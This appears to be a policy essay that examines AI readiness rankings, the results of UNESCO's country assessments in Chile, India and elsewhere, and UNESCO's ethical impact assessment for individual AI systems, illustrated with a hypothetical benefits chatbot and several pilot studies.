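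These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. The indices cover anything from 36 to more than 180 countries, so a rank of 30th can be near the bottom or near the top. One of them measures digital development in general rather than AI readiness. The sub-scores for innovation and research are better evidence of disagreement, because six indices were meant to measure similar things there and their average correlation was still only 0.58.

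Two indices can agree closely without measuring readiness well. The Oxford index and the International Monetary Fund's index have a correlation of 0.93, but in Levy Yeyati's regressions, national income and a marker for whether a country is in Latin America together explain about 40% of the variation in each. The two indices may agree partly because both tend to score richer countries higher.

Rankings also change what governments do, which Levy Yeyati calls "investing for the index". One aim of Saudi Arabia's AI strategy is to rank among the world's top 15 countries in AI. He also mentions Latin American governments that published strategies with almost no budget, often in English, to become more visible in such rankings, though he describes this evidence as anecdotal.

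UNESCO refuses to rank countries because it wants "positive exchanges" between them, and a dialogue about good practice and what data to collect. It still allows comparisons on specific topics. The case against ranking is stronger than UNESCO suggests, because officials who expect to be ranked have a reason to count a vague policy as a yes. UNESCO is not entirely consistent, however, since its statistics include a country's place in a data science ranking by Coursera, a company that sells online courses.

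The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, introduced the OECD.AI Index in a technical paper in February (OECD, 2026). The index uses 28 AI-specific indicators to track how members carry out the OECD's recommendation on AI. It is meant to show each country's strengths and weaknesses relative to other members. On the index's website, the OECD says that it does not intend a ranking, and that the index measures neither overall readiness nor how fully a country has implemented the recommendation in absolute terms. The comparison can help a minister decide which countries to learn from, but it can't show whether a country meets a minimum standard, because even the strongest member may fall short of one.

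A more promising approach is to score individual provisions. Prabhakar and colleagues did this in August 2026 for China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They assessed all of each jurisdiction's laws, guidance and funding programmes up to a fixed date, which avoids counting a yes answer that is out of date. They scored each criterion with ordered anchors, which are written descriptions of what each level requires, and linked every score to the provision that supports it. They recorded legal force separately, so that a detailed voluntary guideline isn't mistaken for a law, and gave no credit for a large economy or more computing power.

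Anchors for UNESCO's redress question might look like this (the wording is only an illustration):

| Level | What the documents provide |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No law or policy mentions redress for harm caused by AI |
| 1 | A policy mentions redress but gives nobody a right to it |
| 2 | A law lets affected people complain to a named body |
| 3 | The law also sets a deadline for a decision and lists the remedies |

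Even without a national total, levels like these would distinguish a paragraph in a strategy from a working law, which now get the same answer. A second reader could check the result, and a government could set level 2 as its minimum. A country that repeated the assessment could also show that it had moved from level 1 to level 2, which is hard to show with free text.

Anchors would not show whether the complaints body ever helps anyone. A country could reach level 3 with one that had never received a complaint. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They assess what a country's policies provide on paper, and do not estimate how well governments enforce them or what results they have.

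UNDP's July 2026 synthesis of 26 national assessments starts from countries where AI is already entering public services, often through purchases and vendors' platforms. UNDP argues that readiness at that point is less about preparing for AI than about diagnosing which conditions are holding a country back and where it is becoming dependent on others. Governments asked for these assessments, so UNDP does not treat the 26 countries as a representative sample.

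Like UNESCO, UNDP published no ranking or combined scores, but it does score individual countries. Montenegro, for example, got 2.4 out of 5 as a user of AI, according to Digital Watch's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)*. UNDP developed the theory behind its readiness assessment with Oxford Insights, but the scores are partly self-assessments because government officials answer the questionnaire in a workshop. Such scores can help a ministry see where it is weakest. Finding out whether the rules work would still require checking how the ministry bought its last AI system and what happened to the people who complained about it.

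## What did the country reports find, and what did governments do next?

Chile has the longest record because it finished its assessment first, in 2023. UNESCO urged the government to pass a data protection law quickly and to start work on rules for AI. Congress passed the data protection law in 2024 but has since postponed its start to October 2027. The AI rules are still a bill, and in December 2026 a new government proposed replacing the text. India's report is less than a year old. The findings for Kenya and Indonesia are easier to trace than any consequences.

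### What UNESCO found in Chile

Chile had good networks, but its laws were old. When UNESCO launched the report, it placed the country among the best in the world for internet speed, but access to high-speed fixed networks was 70% in urban areas and 10% in rural ones. Public spending on research and development was 0.34% of GDP. Among science or mathematics students, 38% of men and 23% of women hoped to be working in the field at age 30.

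Chile's privacy act dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of sixty proposed amendments since then. UNESCO found that the act's penalties were too low, that it did too little to limit what public bodies could do with personal data, and that no single authority enforced it. Chile also had no requirement to tell citizens or consumers when an AI system was in use.

Experts consulted for the report named nine obstacles to AI policy. One was outdated rules in related areas, such as data protection, which held back AI regulation. Another was the four-year presidential term, which made it hard to carry a long-term policy from one government to the next.

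UNESCO made twenty recommendations, ten of them priorities, and named the responsible institutions and a timeframe for each. They are easier to follow up than most of the questionnaire because a reader can check in 2025 whether the science ministry did what UNESCO asked it to do by 2024.

UNESCO asked Chile to "explore" regulatory experiments, "promote" ethical principles and "study" public trust in AI. A ministry can do all of these without changing anything for the people an AI system affects. Even the list of elements for a future AI law includes only "the potential for" impact assessments before deployment in areas such as health and justice. A law could satisfy this wording by allowing such assessments without ever requiring one.

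A few recommendations were firmer. UNESCO suggested that the government publish a report in 2025 on how far it had carried out its new AI action plan, and anyone could check whether that report was published. It also asked for better statistics on AI use in companies. Some figures were already available in May 2024, when the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said at an event that 24% of micro-enterprises and 35% of large companies were adopting AI, according to the country's promotion agency, Marca Chile (2024). It is unclear whether anyone collected these figures because of the assessment.

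### Chile's data protection law

UNESCO asked the government to give the data protection bill "maximum urgency" in 2023 and 2024. The bill had been in Congress since 2017 and was close to approval. Congress passed it, and the law appeared in the official gazette in December 2024, so UNESCO's recommendation could be counted as met.

The law was set to take effect on 1 December 2026 to give companies and public bodies time to prepare. It created a Personal Data Protection Agency to enforce the new duties. Marusic (2026) reported in August, in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, that the agency should have been operating by 1 June but still wasn't. Associations of large companies were asking for a delay, arguing that without an agency they couldn't be certain what the law required.

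In October a Senate committee backed a one-year postponement of Chile's data protection law. According to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the proposal left the law's substantive duties unchanged and enlarged the agency's governing council from three members to five. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported that Congress chose a slightly shorter delay, to 15 October 2027. The postponement was ready to become law on 19 November, less than two weeks before the duties would otherwise have taken effect. According to El Mostrador's report on the final vote, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), the government is to appoint the council early and expects the agency to publish its criteria before the new date.

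The companies' argument was reasonable, because a duty that no agency interprets or enforces is hard to comply with and could have favoured firms willing to interpret it loosely. But the agency was late because the state had missed its own deadline for setting it up, so the government benefited from a delay it had caused. Until October 2027, Chileans whose data a welfare ministry misuses have to rely on the 1999 act, with all the weaknesses UNESCO described.

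The readiness assessment would capture little of this. One question is whether Chile has a data protection law, and a national team could have truthfully answered yes in 1999, 2023 and 2026. The follow-up questions about the law's content would show an improvement after 2024, but none covers whether the law is in force or whether the regulator has any staff.

### Chile's AI bill

A group of Chilean legislators introduced an AI bill in April 2023, two months before UNESCO's consultations in Chile began. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced its own bill in May 2024. By November 2026 the Senate was considering the legislation, and CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) set out its main terms.

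The bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. It would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation of people's behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, identifying people remotely in public places in real time. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would face stricter duties. A new institution would audit high-risk systems and could impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean accounting unit (about US$1.4 million at December 2026 rates).

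These terms would add three parts of an operational check that UNESCO's recommendations lacked: a defined object (high-risk systems), an examiner and a consequence. They don't include a measure or a pass mark for these systems, so the regulator would presumably have to work those out later.

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric as president in March 2026, and his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruent". Ex-Ante's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that she objected to basing it on European legislation, which focuses on preventing risks and banning uses, and preferred the examples of the United States and Singapore. By October she was preparing a version with no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Experts quoted in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el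 giro del gobierno* (2026) warned that the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

The Senate's science committee waited for the new text, but it didn't come. In November the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general terms and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The government filed its replacement that day. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law under which people can develop and use AI without prior authorization. The law focuses on the state's own role and leaves penalties to other general and sector-specific laws.

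The replacement could still be enforceable. A health regulator may know more about a dangerous diagnostic tool than a new AI agency would, and it may already have the power to impose fines. But the sector laws would have to cover the harm, and without risk categories someone else would have to decide which systems need an audit. Congress can still amend the text or reject it.

Supporters of either version can cite UNESCO's report. Boric's bill matches its call for an independent body, banned uses and accountability for harm. Kast's government can cite UNESCO's warning that overregulation raises the cost of innovation, and its recommendation of sandboxes (supervised trials in which companies test products under relaxed rules). Because the report's recommendations fit two such different laws, they can start a debate in Congress but can't determine which version should pass.

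Meanwhile, the original gap remains. UNESCO (2024) reported that more than 100 Chilean public services were already using AI in May 2024. *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a late-November opinion column in El Mostrador, complained that Chile had administrative, data and cybersecurity rules but no general rule requiring audits of high-risk systems or requiring the state to tell people when such a system influenced a public decision. UNESCO had reported much the same gap three years earlier.

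### India: guidelines before the report

India's report, published in February 2026, describes a much larger AI industry. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* gives two of the report's headline findings, that India has about 16% of the world's AI talent and that it has filed more than 86,000 AI-related patents since 2010. These figures are signs of technical activity, but they have little bearing on whether a person in Bihar can challenge an automated decision about her ration card.

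To address gaps in India's AI readiness, UNESCO called for stronger legal frameworks, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to stop AI from widening social inequality. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* also lists better access to high-quality datasets and support for workers whose jobs change as priorities. These summaries give no deadlines or targets for any of these recommendations, so it would be hard to show later that India had failed to carry them out.

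India's main policy on AI governance, a set of voluntary national guidelines, came before the report. The electronics and IT ministry, which also presented the UNESCO assessment, published the guidelines in November 2025. The ministry concluded that existing laws could deal with many of the risks, with amendments where gaps appeared, and that India did not need a separate AI law for now.

The guidelines came out three months before the report, so they can't be a response to it. The assessment was already under way by then and could still have influenced them, but that would be hard to demonstrate. India had also passed a data protection act in August 2023, about a year before the assessment's consultations started.

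UNESCO's call for stronger legal frameworks is compatible with the ministry's position, because amending existing laws would count as strengthening the framework. It would be more useful to know which laws UNESCO considers too weak and what a company should have to prove under stronger ones. The guidelines are voluntary, and no regulator can fine a developer for ignoring them.

### Kenya, Indonesia and the gaps UNESCO found elsewhere

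UNESCO's 2025 submission to the UN commission on science and technology used results from several countries to illustrate recurring problems. Kenya has a gap in internet access between towns and rural areas, and most of its nine data centres are in Nairobi. UNESCO concluded that rural researchers need secure and affordable infrastructure nearby. Indonesia spends 0.2% of its GDP on research and development and needs nine million more technology workers by 2030, so UNESCO called for investment in researchers and data scientists who understand AI.

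These are goals for public spending, and a government could pursue them for years without adopting any rule about AI. UNESCO doesn't trace what either government did afterwards. Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, but that is weak evidence that the assessment prompted it, and publishing a strategy doesn't provide a data centre for rural researchers. Indonesia had published its own AI strategy in 2020.

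Across the countries, UNESCO described five recurring gaps, one for each dimension of the questionnaire:

| Dimension | Recurring gap | UNESCO's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | Unclear rules for sharing and managing data | Chilean ministries struggled to coordinate on data quality |
| Social and cultural | Too few women, rural people and speakers of local languages in research and data | In Senegal, fewer than 30% of students in science and technology are women |
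| Scientific and educational | Lack of technical skills | In South Africa, 15% of people have basic digital skills, against about 44% worldwide |
| Economic | Too little money for research | Indonesia's research spending |
| Technological | Infrastructure concentrated in cities | Kenya's data centres |

This list is useful, but the commission had asked about obstacles to using AI and data for science, so a missing complaints procedure was unlikely to be mentioned even if every country lacked one. One would also expect poorer countries to have problems with skills, research money and infrastructure, even without a questionnaire about AI ethics.

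UNESCO states that in Senegal, agricultural AI tools and environmental models worked poorly in rural areas and local languages when their developers had trained them only on data from urban, French-speaking regions. This is the only finding in the summary about how AI systems performed, but UNESCO doesn't name the tools or give their error rates. A ministry of agriculture would need both to decide whether to stop using a particular tool.

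UNESCO's 2025 summary also linked Chile's problems more closely than the country report did. UNESCO wrote that poor coordination on data "had resulted in" a lack of environmental policy for AI, gaps in officials' knowledge and missing information about effects on vulnerable groups. Chile's own report lists the data problem, the knowledge gaps and the missing ethical analysis as separate obstacles. They may well be connected, but the list doesn't show that fixing data sharing would fix the others.

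### What became of the recommendations

Chile and India are the countries where a recommendation can be compared with a later or existing instrument. The table includes Chile's cybersecurity bill, which UNESCO wanted Congress to treat as equally urgent.

| Recommendation | What the government adopted | Does it contain a testable duty? | Who enforces it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chile: speed up the data protection bill | A law passed in 2024, postponed to October 2027 | Yes, but not yet in force | A new agency, not yet set up in November 2026 |
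| Chile: speed up the cybersecurity bill | A law passed in 2024 | Yes, for example deadlines for reporting serious incidents | The National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Chile: prepare an AI law and a specialised body | A bill in the Senate, with a replacement text filed in December 2026 | None in force | Nobody yet |
| Chile: update the national AI policy | A new policy and action plan in May 2024 | Not for developers or users of AI | The science ministry coordinates the policy |
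| India: strengthen the legal framework | Voluntary guidelines, published before the report | No | Nobody |

The cybersecurity law is the clearest success in the table. It has duties, a regulator and penalties, and it took effect while the data protection law was still pending. It is also the least specific to AI. A hospital has to report a serious attack on its network whether or not it uses AI, but it wouldn't have to make that report if an AI system wrongly refused patients treatment without being hacked.

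The policy update was the easiest recommendation for Chile to carry out because the science ministry could do most of it itself. New duties for companies required Congress to act, and enforcing them required an agency with staff and a budget. Chile got further on recommendations that required fewer other institutions to act. The same may well be true elsewhere, though this is only one country.

Many governments seem to have gone no further than writing a strategy. The *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025*, a regional comparison from CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America, found more national AI strategies than before, but no financing or ways to implement them. Chile did better. Its 2021 policy, which came two years before UNESCO's report, included 185 initiatives and about US$32 million in public money.

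### Did the assessments cause any of this?

UNESCO has claimed a good deal of credit. In a May 2024 news release, it announced that Chile had launched its updated policy and introduced an AI bill "following" UNESCO's recommendations. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, called UNESCO an "essential player". Etcheverry also gave UNESCO credit, saying that the update had specifically incorporated the assessment's results. She told Indice Latam that those results had been invaluable for focusing the ministry's work on social and cultural effects, ethical principles and transparency.

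The minister's account is direct evidence of what her policy contains, even though she gave it at a launch. But it doesn't show that Chile would have had no new policy, or no AI bill, without UNESCO.

The dates make the larger claim doubtful. The data protection bill was six years old and in its final stages when UNESCO recommended it, and the cybersecurity bill was already in its second chamber. Legislators had introduced an AI bill before the consultations began. The ministry was also already planning to update its policy, and Foresight Consulting (2024), the consultancy that drafted Chile's report, describes the assessment in its lessons from the project as "a complementary exercise" for the ministry.

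Other countries passed their data protection laws before UNESCO launched the readiness questionnaire, so the assessment can't have caused them. Senegal passed its law in 2008, South Africa in 2013, Kenya in 2019 and Indonesia in 2022, two months before the launch. AI strategies were also spreading without UNESCO's help. Indice Latam cites a count of 62 national strategies by 2023, when no country had yet published a readiness report.

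Chile's bill seems to draw more on the European Union's AI Act than on UNESCO's Recommendation. The Senate describes the Act as the bill's inspiration, and the bill's four levels of risk closely follow the European scheme, while the Recommendation has no such levels. The ban on social scoring could have come from either source, because both contain one. The ban on real-time biometric identification in public, with exceptions, is much more distinctively European. Kast's government evidently saw the same influence, since it attacked the bill for following Europe.

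UNESCO may still have strengthened the European influence on Chile's bill. Its country report recommended studying how AI regulation was developing in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere before Chile drafted its own law. That advice may have led Chilean officials to read the European text more closely, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the bill's resemblance to that text is due to UNESCO.

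No published evaluation appears to have tried to determine what would have happened without the assessments. UNESCO's projects include "iterative evaluation" of the assessment process, and a synthesis of the completed assessments is under way. These could improve the questionnaire, but comparing countries that have all completed the assessment can't show what difference it made.

A better test is possible because donors have paid for the assessments in waves. An evaluator could compare countries from an early wave with similar countries still waiting for a later one, counting how many in each group had adopted a new duty with a working regulator after two or three years. The count would have to exclude laws already before parliament, or Chile would score well for bills UNESCO didn't start. Governments that volunteer early may also be keener on regulation than those that volunteer late, which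 could bias the comparison. With a few dozen countries, the answer would be rough, but more reliable than a press release.

### The case for bringing ministries together

Defenders could reply that the assessments should not be judged by whether they led to legislation, since a short diagnostic exercise was never likely to create a regulator. On this view, an assessment succeeded if it got officials to talk to each other and gave them something to put in the next strategy.

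Foresight's account supports this. Officials from different ministries were busy and gave little useful information when the consultants approached them one by one. Once they met as a steering committee in August 2023, they were eager to tell each other what they were doing with AI. The meetings showed that ministries such as education and social development, which had combined databases to run welfare programmes, already had guidelines, while others were only beginning to look at AI.

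The regional workshops also produced ideas that a ministry in Santiago might have missed. People in the north talked about AI in mining, and people in the south about its environmental impact. The recommendation for a working group on AI and culture came out of these discussions. Foresight credits broad participation with helping Chile's 2021 strategy survive the previous change of government.

Broad participation did less for the AI bill. Despite wide consultation in 2023, the next government set out to replace the bill's whole approach. Participation may protect a general strategy better than a law, because companies can ask a new government to remove the costs a law imposes on them. Kast's government was entitled to change course after winning an election. UNESCO had recorded the four-year presidential cycle as an obstacle, but its recommendations could not prevent such changes.

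The meetings also worked because they weren't presented as evaluations, but this limits their use as a check. Foresight found that officials opened up when the consultants asked about their work on AI "without framing it as an evaluation". The heading of that lesson adds that policymakers were eager to share how they used AI even if they weren't using it. Officials who feel safe will volunteer problems they would otherwise hide, which is very helpful for writing a strategy. But they may also exaggerate, and no one in the meetings is responsible for checking their claims.

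The assessment probably improved Chile's policy and helped its ministries understand one another. Given the low cost, that may be enough to justify doing one. There is much less evidence for UNESCO's stronger suggestion that the assessment led to the AI bill, and none of the new duties in force in Chile by late 2026 clearly resulted from it. A government that wants such duties has to fund an agency and win votes in its own parliament, which UNESCO's consultants can't do for it.

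## How does the ethical impact assessment judge a single AI system?

UNESCO wrote the ethical impact assessment for officials deciding whether to buy a particular AI system, such as a chatbot for a city. A country report can help a government choose which laws to write, but it is little use for that decision. The project team, made up of the buyers and, where necessary, the supplier's staff, describes the system, answers questions about safeguards, and rates the harms it can foresee. The team should then know much more about what could go wrong, but it must still decide whether to go ahead, because almost none of the answers lead to a fixed verdict.

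Suppose a city wants a chatbot that answers residents' questions about welfare benefits. Some of its advice will be wrong. A mother might ask about child benefit, read that she doesn't qualify when she does, and never apply.

### Screening the project

The assessment opens with scoping questions in four parts. In the project description, the team sets out what the system is for, what stage the project has reached, and whether users can opt out of the system's output, challenge it or reverse it. The team also lists anything the system depends on, such as another company's language model, and the risks of each dependency. The city would probably be buying a fairly thin layer of software on top of such a model, so some of the chatbot's flaws would be outside both the city's and the supplier's control.

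To judge proportionality, UNESCO next asks whether the team has considered reaching the same goal without AI, and why it prefers AI. For benefits advice, the obvious alternative is a web page with an eligibility calculator, which applies the legal rules the same way every time. This is one of the most useful questions in the assessment, because a team that starts early enough will face it before anyone has signed a contract. But UNESCO sets no standard for a good answer, so a team could complete the field by writing only "residents like chatbots".

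This part also contains the assessment's only outright prohibitions, on social scoring and mass surveillance, which are the closest it comes to failing a system. Before continuing, a team should confirm that the Recommendation doesn't prohibit its project, so a system intended for either purpose should go no further.

The team also has to consider whether someone else could adapt the system for those purposes. A benefits chatbot's logs, for example, would show who had asked about debt, illness or losing a job, and another department could use them to profile people. If such a use is possible, the project can continue, but UNESCO asks what safeguards are in place.

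The bans on social scoring and mass surveillance are weaker in practice than they sound, because the tool doesn't define either term and the team judges its own project. For example, some people would call software that ranks benefit applicants by fraud risk, partly using their record of unpaid bills, social scoring, while others would call it ordinary fraud control. A team that wants the software will probably call it fraud control.

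The third part covers governance. The team names the person with the final say and the people responsible for each area of work. It also considers its own diversity, using a worksheet on how members' backgrounds affect what they notice. The worksheet comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

The fourth is a plan for involving the people the system will affect. The team works out who has the least power to influence the project, whom to consult, and how much their views will count. UNESCO doesn't want this to become a checklist exercise, but it sets no minimum weight for those views, so a team could truthfully write that they will count for very little.

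### Questions about safeguards

The rest of the assessment has seven sections on the Recommendation's ten principles. There are only seven because the scoping questions already cover proportionality and multi-stakeholder governance, and UNESCO combines transparency with accountability. The first half of each section contains questions about safeguards, and the second contains tables for rating the system's good and bad effects.

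The impact assessment has about a hundred safeguard questions, counting sub-questions, and more than a third concern transparency and accountability. Many are more specific than anything in the readiness assessment. For example, the team has to say who reviews complaints, how long reviews and corrections take, and how people find out that they can ask for an explanation. A team that answers honestly will notice if the city has no complaints procedure.

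The fairness questions also go further than the Recommendation. The team reports whether it has tested the system with different groups and whether accuracy differed between them. It also has to name the technical definition of fairness the system uses, such as equal approval rates, so somebody has to choose one. However, UNESCO accepts any definition and any gap in accuracy. If the chatbot answered 97% of questions correctly in Spanish and 85% in an indigenous language, the team would have to describe the difference but could still launch the chatbot in both languages.

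In the introduction to the safety section, UNESCO compares AI with new cars and medicines, which have to pass safety tests before anyone can use them. The corresponding question is much less demanding: "Has the AI system been tested prior to use?" A team can truthfully answer yes even if the system failed its tests. The team also describes the testing procedure and, if the system is already running, reports how it tested the system's robustness and what the results were.

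Some questions don't suit a chatbot that only gives advice. In the section on human oversight, the team says whether the system has the authority to make decisions that affect people. If it does, the team must also say whether a person meaningfully oversees each decision before it takes effect. The benefits chatbot has no such authority, so the team can answer no and skip the follow-up. But the mother who believes the chatbot and never applies ends up without the money, just as if an official had refused her. She may be worse off, because she has no refusal to appeal. A careful team could raise this problem under a later question about the risk of people relying too much on the system, but it isn't required to.

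Buyers often know too little about how a supplier built its system to answer every question themselves. UNESCO tells them to put the remaining questions to the supplier, possibly as part of the tender. It also allows less detail when a project is small or urgent. This is understandable for small projects, but teams are most likely to overlook something when a project is urgent.

### One harm, two sets of ratings

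In the second half of each section, the team writes down possible harms and rates them. UNESCO adapted the ratings from human rights impact assessments, which companies use to examine how their business affects people. Three of them have four levels each:

| | Gravity | Remediability | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | Catastrophic: for example, death or irreversible injury | Very low: the harm may be irreversible | Very high: highly probable |
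| | Critical: significant and lasting damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity | Low: people can recover, with serious difficulty and lasting effects | High: probable |
| | Serious: temporary damage of the same kinds | Medium: people can recover despite some difficulty | Medium: possible |
| Mildest | Moderate or minor: no significant, lasting or temporary damage of these kinds | High: people can recover without any problem | Low: improbable |

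The fourth rating, scope, covers who would suffer the harm and for how long. The team lists people affected directly, people affected indirectly through them, such as their families, and anyone else it might not have expected to be affected. It then chooses a timescale, from short-term to intergenerational.

Now suppose two teams assess the same benefits chatbot and have the same evidence. In tests, 2% of its answers about benefits were wrong, and the city expects 10,000 such questions a month. Both teams fill in a row for the harm "an eligible resident reads that she doesn't qualify and doesn't apply":

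| Rating | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity | Moderate or minor: most people will check with the benefits office | Critical: a family that goes months without the money could lose its home |
| Scope | Residents who ask about benefits; short-term | Those residents and their children; medium-term |
| Remediability | Medium: she can apply later, at some extra cost | Low: she can apply later, but she loses the payments she missed |
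| Likelihood | Low: 98 answers in 100 are right | Very high: about 200 answers a month will be wrong |

The teams disagreed about gravity because Team A was thinking of a typical resident and Team B of a very poor one, but neither made a mistake. UNESCO wants teams to note when some groups would suffer more than others, and a separate row for each group would remove much of this disagreement.

The difference on remediability arises because UNESCO's examples include "extra costs" under medium and "economic loss" under low, and a missed benefit payment is arguably both.

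Likelihood is the most troubling case because both teams started from the same number. Team A considered the chance that one resident gets a wrong answer, while Team B considered the chance that anyone in the city does. UNESCO doesn't specify which to use, or over what period. It suggests judging likelihood by what users want, what developers want, the law, and how well users understand AI. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it oddly leaves out the system's measured error rate, which would usually be the best evidence.

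The two teams might even put the harm in different sections. Wrong advice could belong under safety, fairness, human oversight or transparency, and UNESCO acknowledges that many harms involve several principles. Its sample entry for the safety table, "there is no way to detect data poisoning", adds to the confusion because it describes a missing safeguard. A team can't sensibly rate its gravity until it has worked out who would be hurt and how.

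### From ratings to a decision

The assessment rates gravity, remediability and likelihood on four levels each, so a harm can have 64 different combinations of ratings, before counting scope. Neither the assessment nor its annex has a rule for turning these ratings into a decision. UNESCO groups gravity, scope and remediability under "severity" but gives no method for combining them or for weighing harms against benefits. A team could rate a harm as catastrophic, almost impossible to repair and highly probable, and still buy the system without breaking any rule in the tool.

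Under the annex's priority rule, teams should first prevent or reduce the most severe harms and those that could not be repaired if the response came late. This helps a team decide what to fix first, but not when to abandon the project.

There are good reasons not to attach a rule to these ratings. If "critical" and "very high" together blocked a purchase, the rule would stop Team B's city from buying the chatbot but not Team A's. Teams would also soon learn to avoid the ratings that block a purchase. UNESCO itself admits that severity partly reflects the "arbitrary judgement of project teams". Some governments have nevertheless made scored impact assessments a legal requirement.

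A rule would work better if it used a measure that both teams would apply the same way. Caseworkers could write 500 questions about benefits, with the correct answers, and the city could reject any chatbot that got more than a fixed share wrong. Somebody would still have to choose that share, and the error rate of the city's telephone line is a reasonable starting point, since a chatbot that is wrong less often than the staff may be an improvement even if it is far from perfect.

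### The team's own stopping rule

The closest thing to a pass mark is a field in the table of harms for each principle, where the team describes "the extreme cases that would warrant immediate stopping of the AI system". The team also describes less extreme cases that would call for an investigation and redress, and says how long redress would take. For safety harms, UNESCO also asks how the team will keep the harm from happening again.

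One team might write that the city will stop the chatbot "if it causes serious harm to residents". Another might write that a benefits officer will check 200 of the chatbot's answers every week, and that the city will switch off benefits advice the same day if more than six are wrong. UNESCO would accept either answer, but the second has all six parts of an operational check and the first has almost none. In the second answer, the object is the chatbot's benefits advice, the measure is the number of wrong answers, the pass mark is no more than six, the evidence is the weekly sample, the examiner is the benefits officer, and the consequence is switching off the advice.

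Even the better rule can give false alarms. If the chatbot's true error rate stayed at 2%, a weekly sample would contain four wrong answers on average, but by chance it would contain more than six about one week in nine. The city might want a larger sample, or two bad weeks in a row, before it cuts off a service that people use.

The bigger weakness is that the team proposing the system also chooses the number. UNESCO doesn't require anyone outside the project to approve it, and describes the assessment as a "living document" that the team updates as the project develops. Updates make sense for a description of risks, which will change, but they also let the team change the stopping rule, so a team whose chatbot gets seven answers wrong can raise the limit to ten. The field also applies to a system that is already running, and the assessment has no equivalent field for results that should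 stop the city from launching the chatbot.

Two other suggestions in the assessment could make a stopping rule much stronger. UNESCO recommends using the answers to write requirements into the supplier's contract, where a city could include the limit of six wrong answers and the right to withhold payment. UNESCO also encourages public bodies to publish their completed assessments, and publishing the limit would at least make it embarrassing to raise it after a bad week. Both steps are optional, and a team unsure of its system has the least reason to take them.

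### Turning the assessment into a score

In *From principles to practice*, Isaifan, Tawalbeh and Hasna (2025) tried to use UNESCO's impact assessment to judge which AI teaching platforms were suitable for schools in the Gulf. They work at Qatar's national committee for qualifications and academic accreditation. They turned the assessment into 18 criteria, scored seven platforms on a five-point scale for each, and converted the totals into percentages.

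Khanmigo scored highest, at 74.4%, and was rated "Recommended with Minor Adaptation". CENTURY Tech and MATHia each scored 67.8%. The other four scored between 52.2% and 58.9% and were rated as needing significant localization.

An official can use a result like this because it compares products on the same criteria, attaches a recommendation to each score, and comes from people who don't sell the products. A buyer working through UNESCO's original tool could spend a day on each platform and still not know which to choose.

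The published percentages match a simple sum of marks out of 90, with every criterion counting equally. A platform that dropped from the best mark to the worst on one criterion, such as privacy, would therefore lose only 4.4 percentage points. Khanmigo led the next two platforms by 6.6 points, so it would still have come first after such a drop. Knewton Alta finished ahead of AltSchool by one mark out of 90, and two reasonable assessors might easily differ by more than that.

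A total score can hide a serious weakness, as it can in a country ranking. Isaifan and colleagues found that Khanmigo didn't adequately support Arabic, the language of instruction in the Gulf. Their plan for introducing the tool includes adding Arabic, adapting the curriculum and hosting data locally. These are substantial changes, although the adaptation is described as "minor". In UNESCO's table, a team could have listed "pupils can't follow the lesson" as a separate harm and named it as a reason to stop.

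Two Arabic-language platforms, Noon Academy and Fanar, got no score because there was too little public documentation to assess them. A company could therefore avoid a poor transparency score by publishing nothing.

The study also adapts the impact assessment loosely. Isaifan and colleagues describe the tool as five phases of a system's life, from before design to decommissioning, whereas UNESCO arranged it by principle. The researchers also added criteria for teaching and local culture. Khanmigo's score of 74.4% is therefore their own judgement of how well it suits Gulf classrooms, not the share of UNESCO's requirements it meets.

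### The Latin American pilots

UNESCO tested the impact assessment in three countries with GobLab UAI, the public innovation lab of Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University. The fullest account available is a case study from Apolitical, an online network for public servants. The case study, a secondary source written partly by AI, gives 2024 as the launch year. The participating institutions may have fuller records.

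| Country | Who took part | AI system | Main issue raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colombia | Bogotá's city government | Chatico, a chatbot for residents | How the city managed people's data, and whether oversight of the chatbot was sufficient |
| Peru | Five public bodies, brought together by the government's digital secretariat | Systems in agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education | The assessment has to fit very different systems |
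| Paraguay | Excelsis, a private firm | A generative AI chatbot for company data | The assessment didn't match the country's existing rules |

Chatico is similar to the benefits chatbot in the example. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), residents can use it to check whether someone receives Bogotá's guaranteed minimum income and to see the status of their Sisbén survey, which Colombia uses to decide who is eligible for social programmes. A wrong answer to either question could cost a poor household money. Apolitical says Bogotá's assessment covered privacy, transparency and governance, but doesn't mention whether anyone checked how often Chatico was wrong.

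The city had also launched Chatico in June 2022, before UNESCO published the assessment, according to the city government (Alcaldía Mayor de Bogotá, 2023). The pilot could therefore show whether the questions help a team examine a running system, but not whether they would change a decision to buy one, which is the assessment's main purpose.

Teams typically needed one or two sessions of about half a day each. That is a small time commitment, but the assessment has roughly 140 questions, counting sub-questions and the scoping part. A team that worked for eight hours and skipped the tables would have three to four minutes per question. Unless participants prepared answers beforehand, they can't have examined much evidence. They may have spent the time identifying the questions nobody could answer, which would still be useful.

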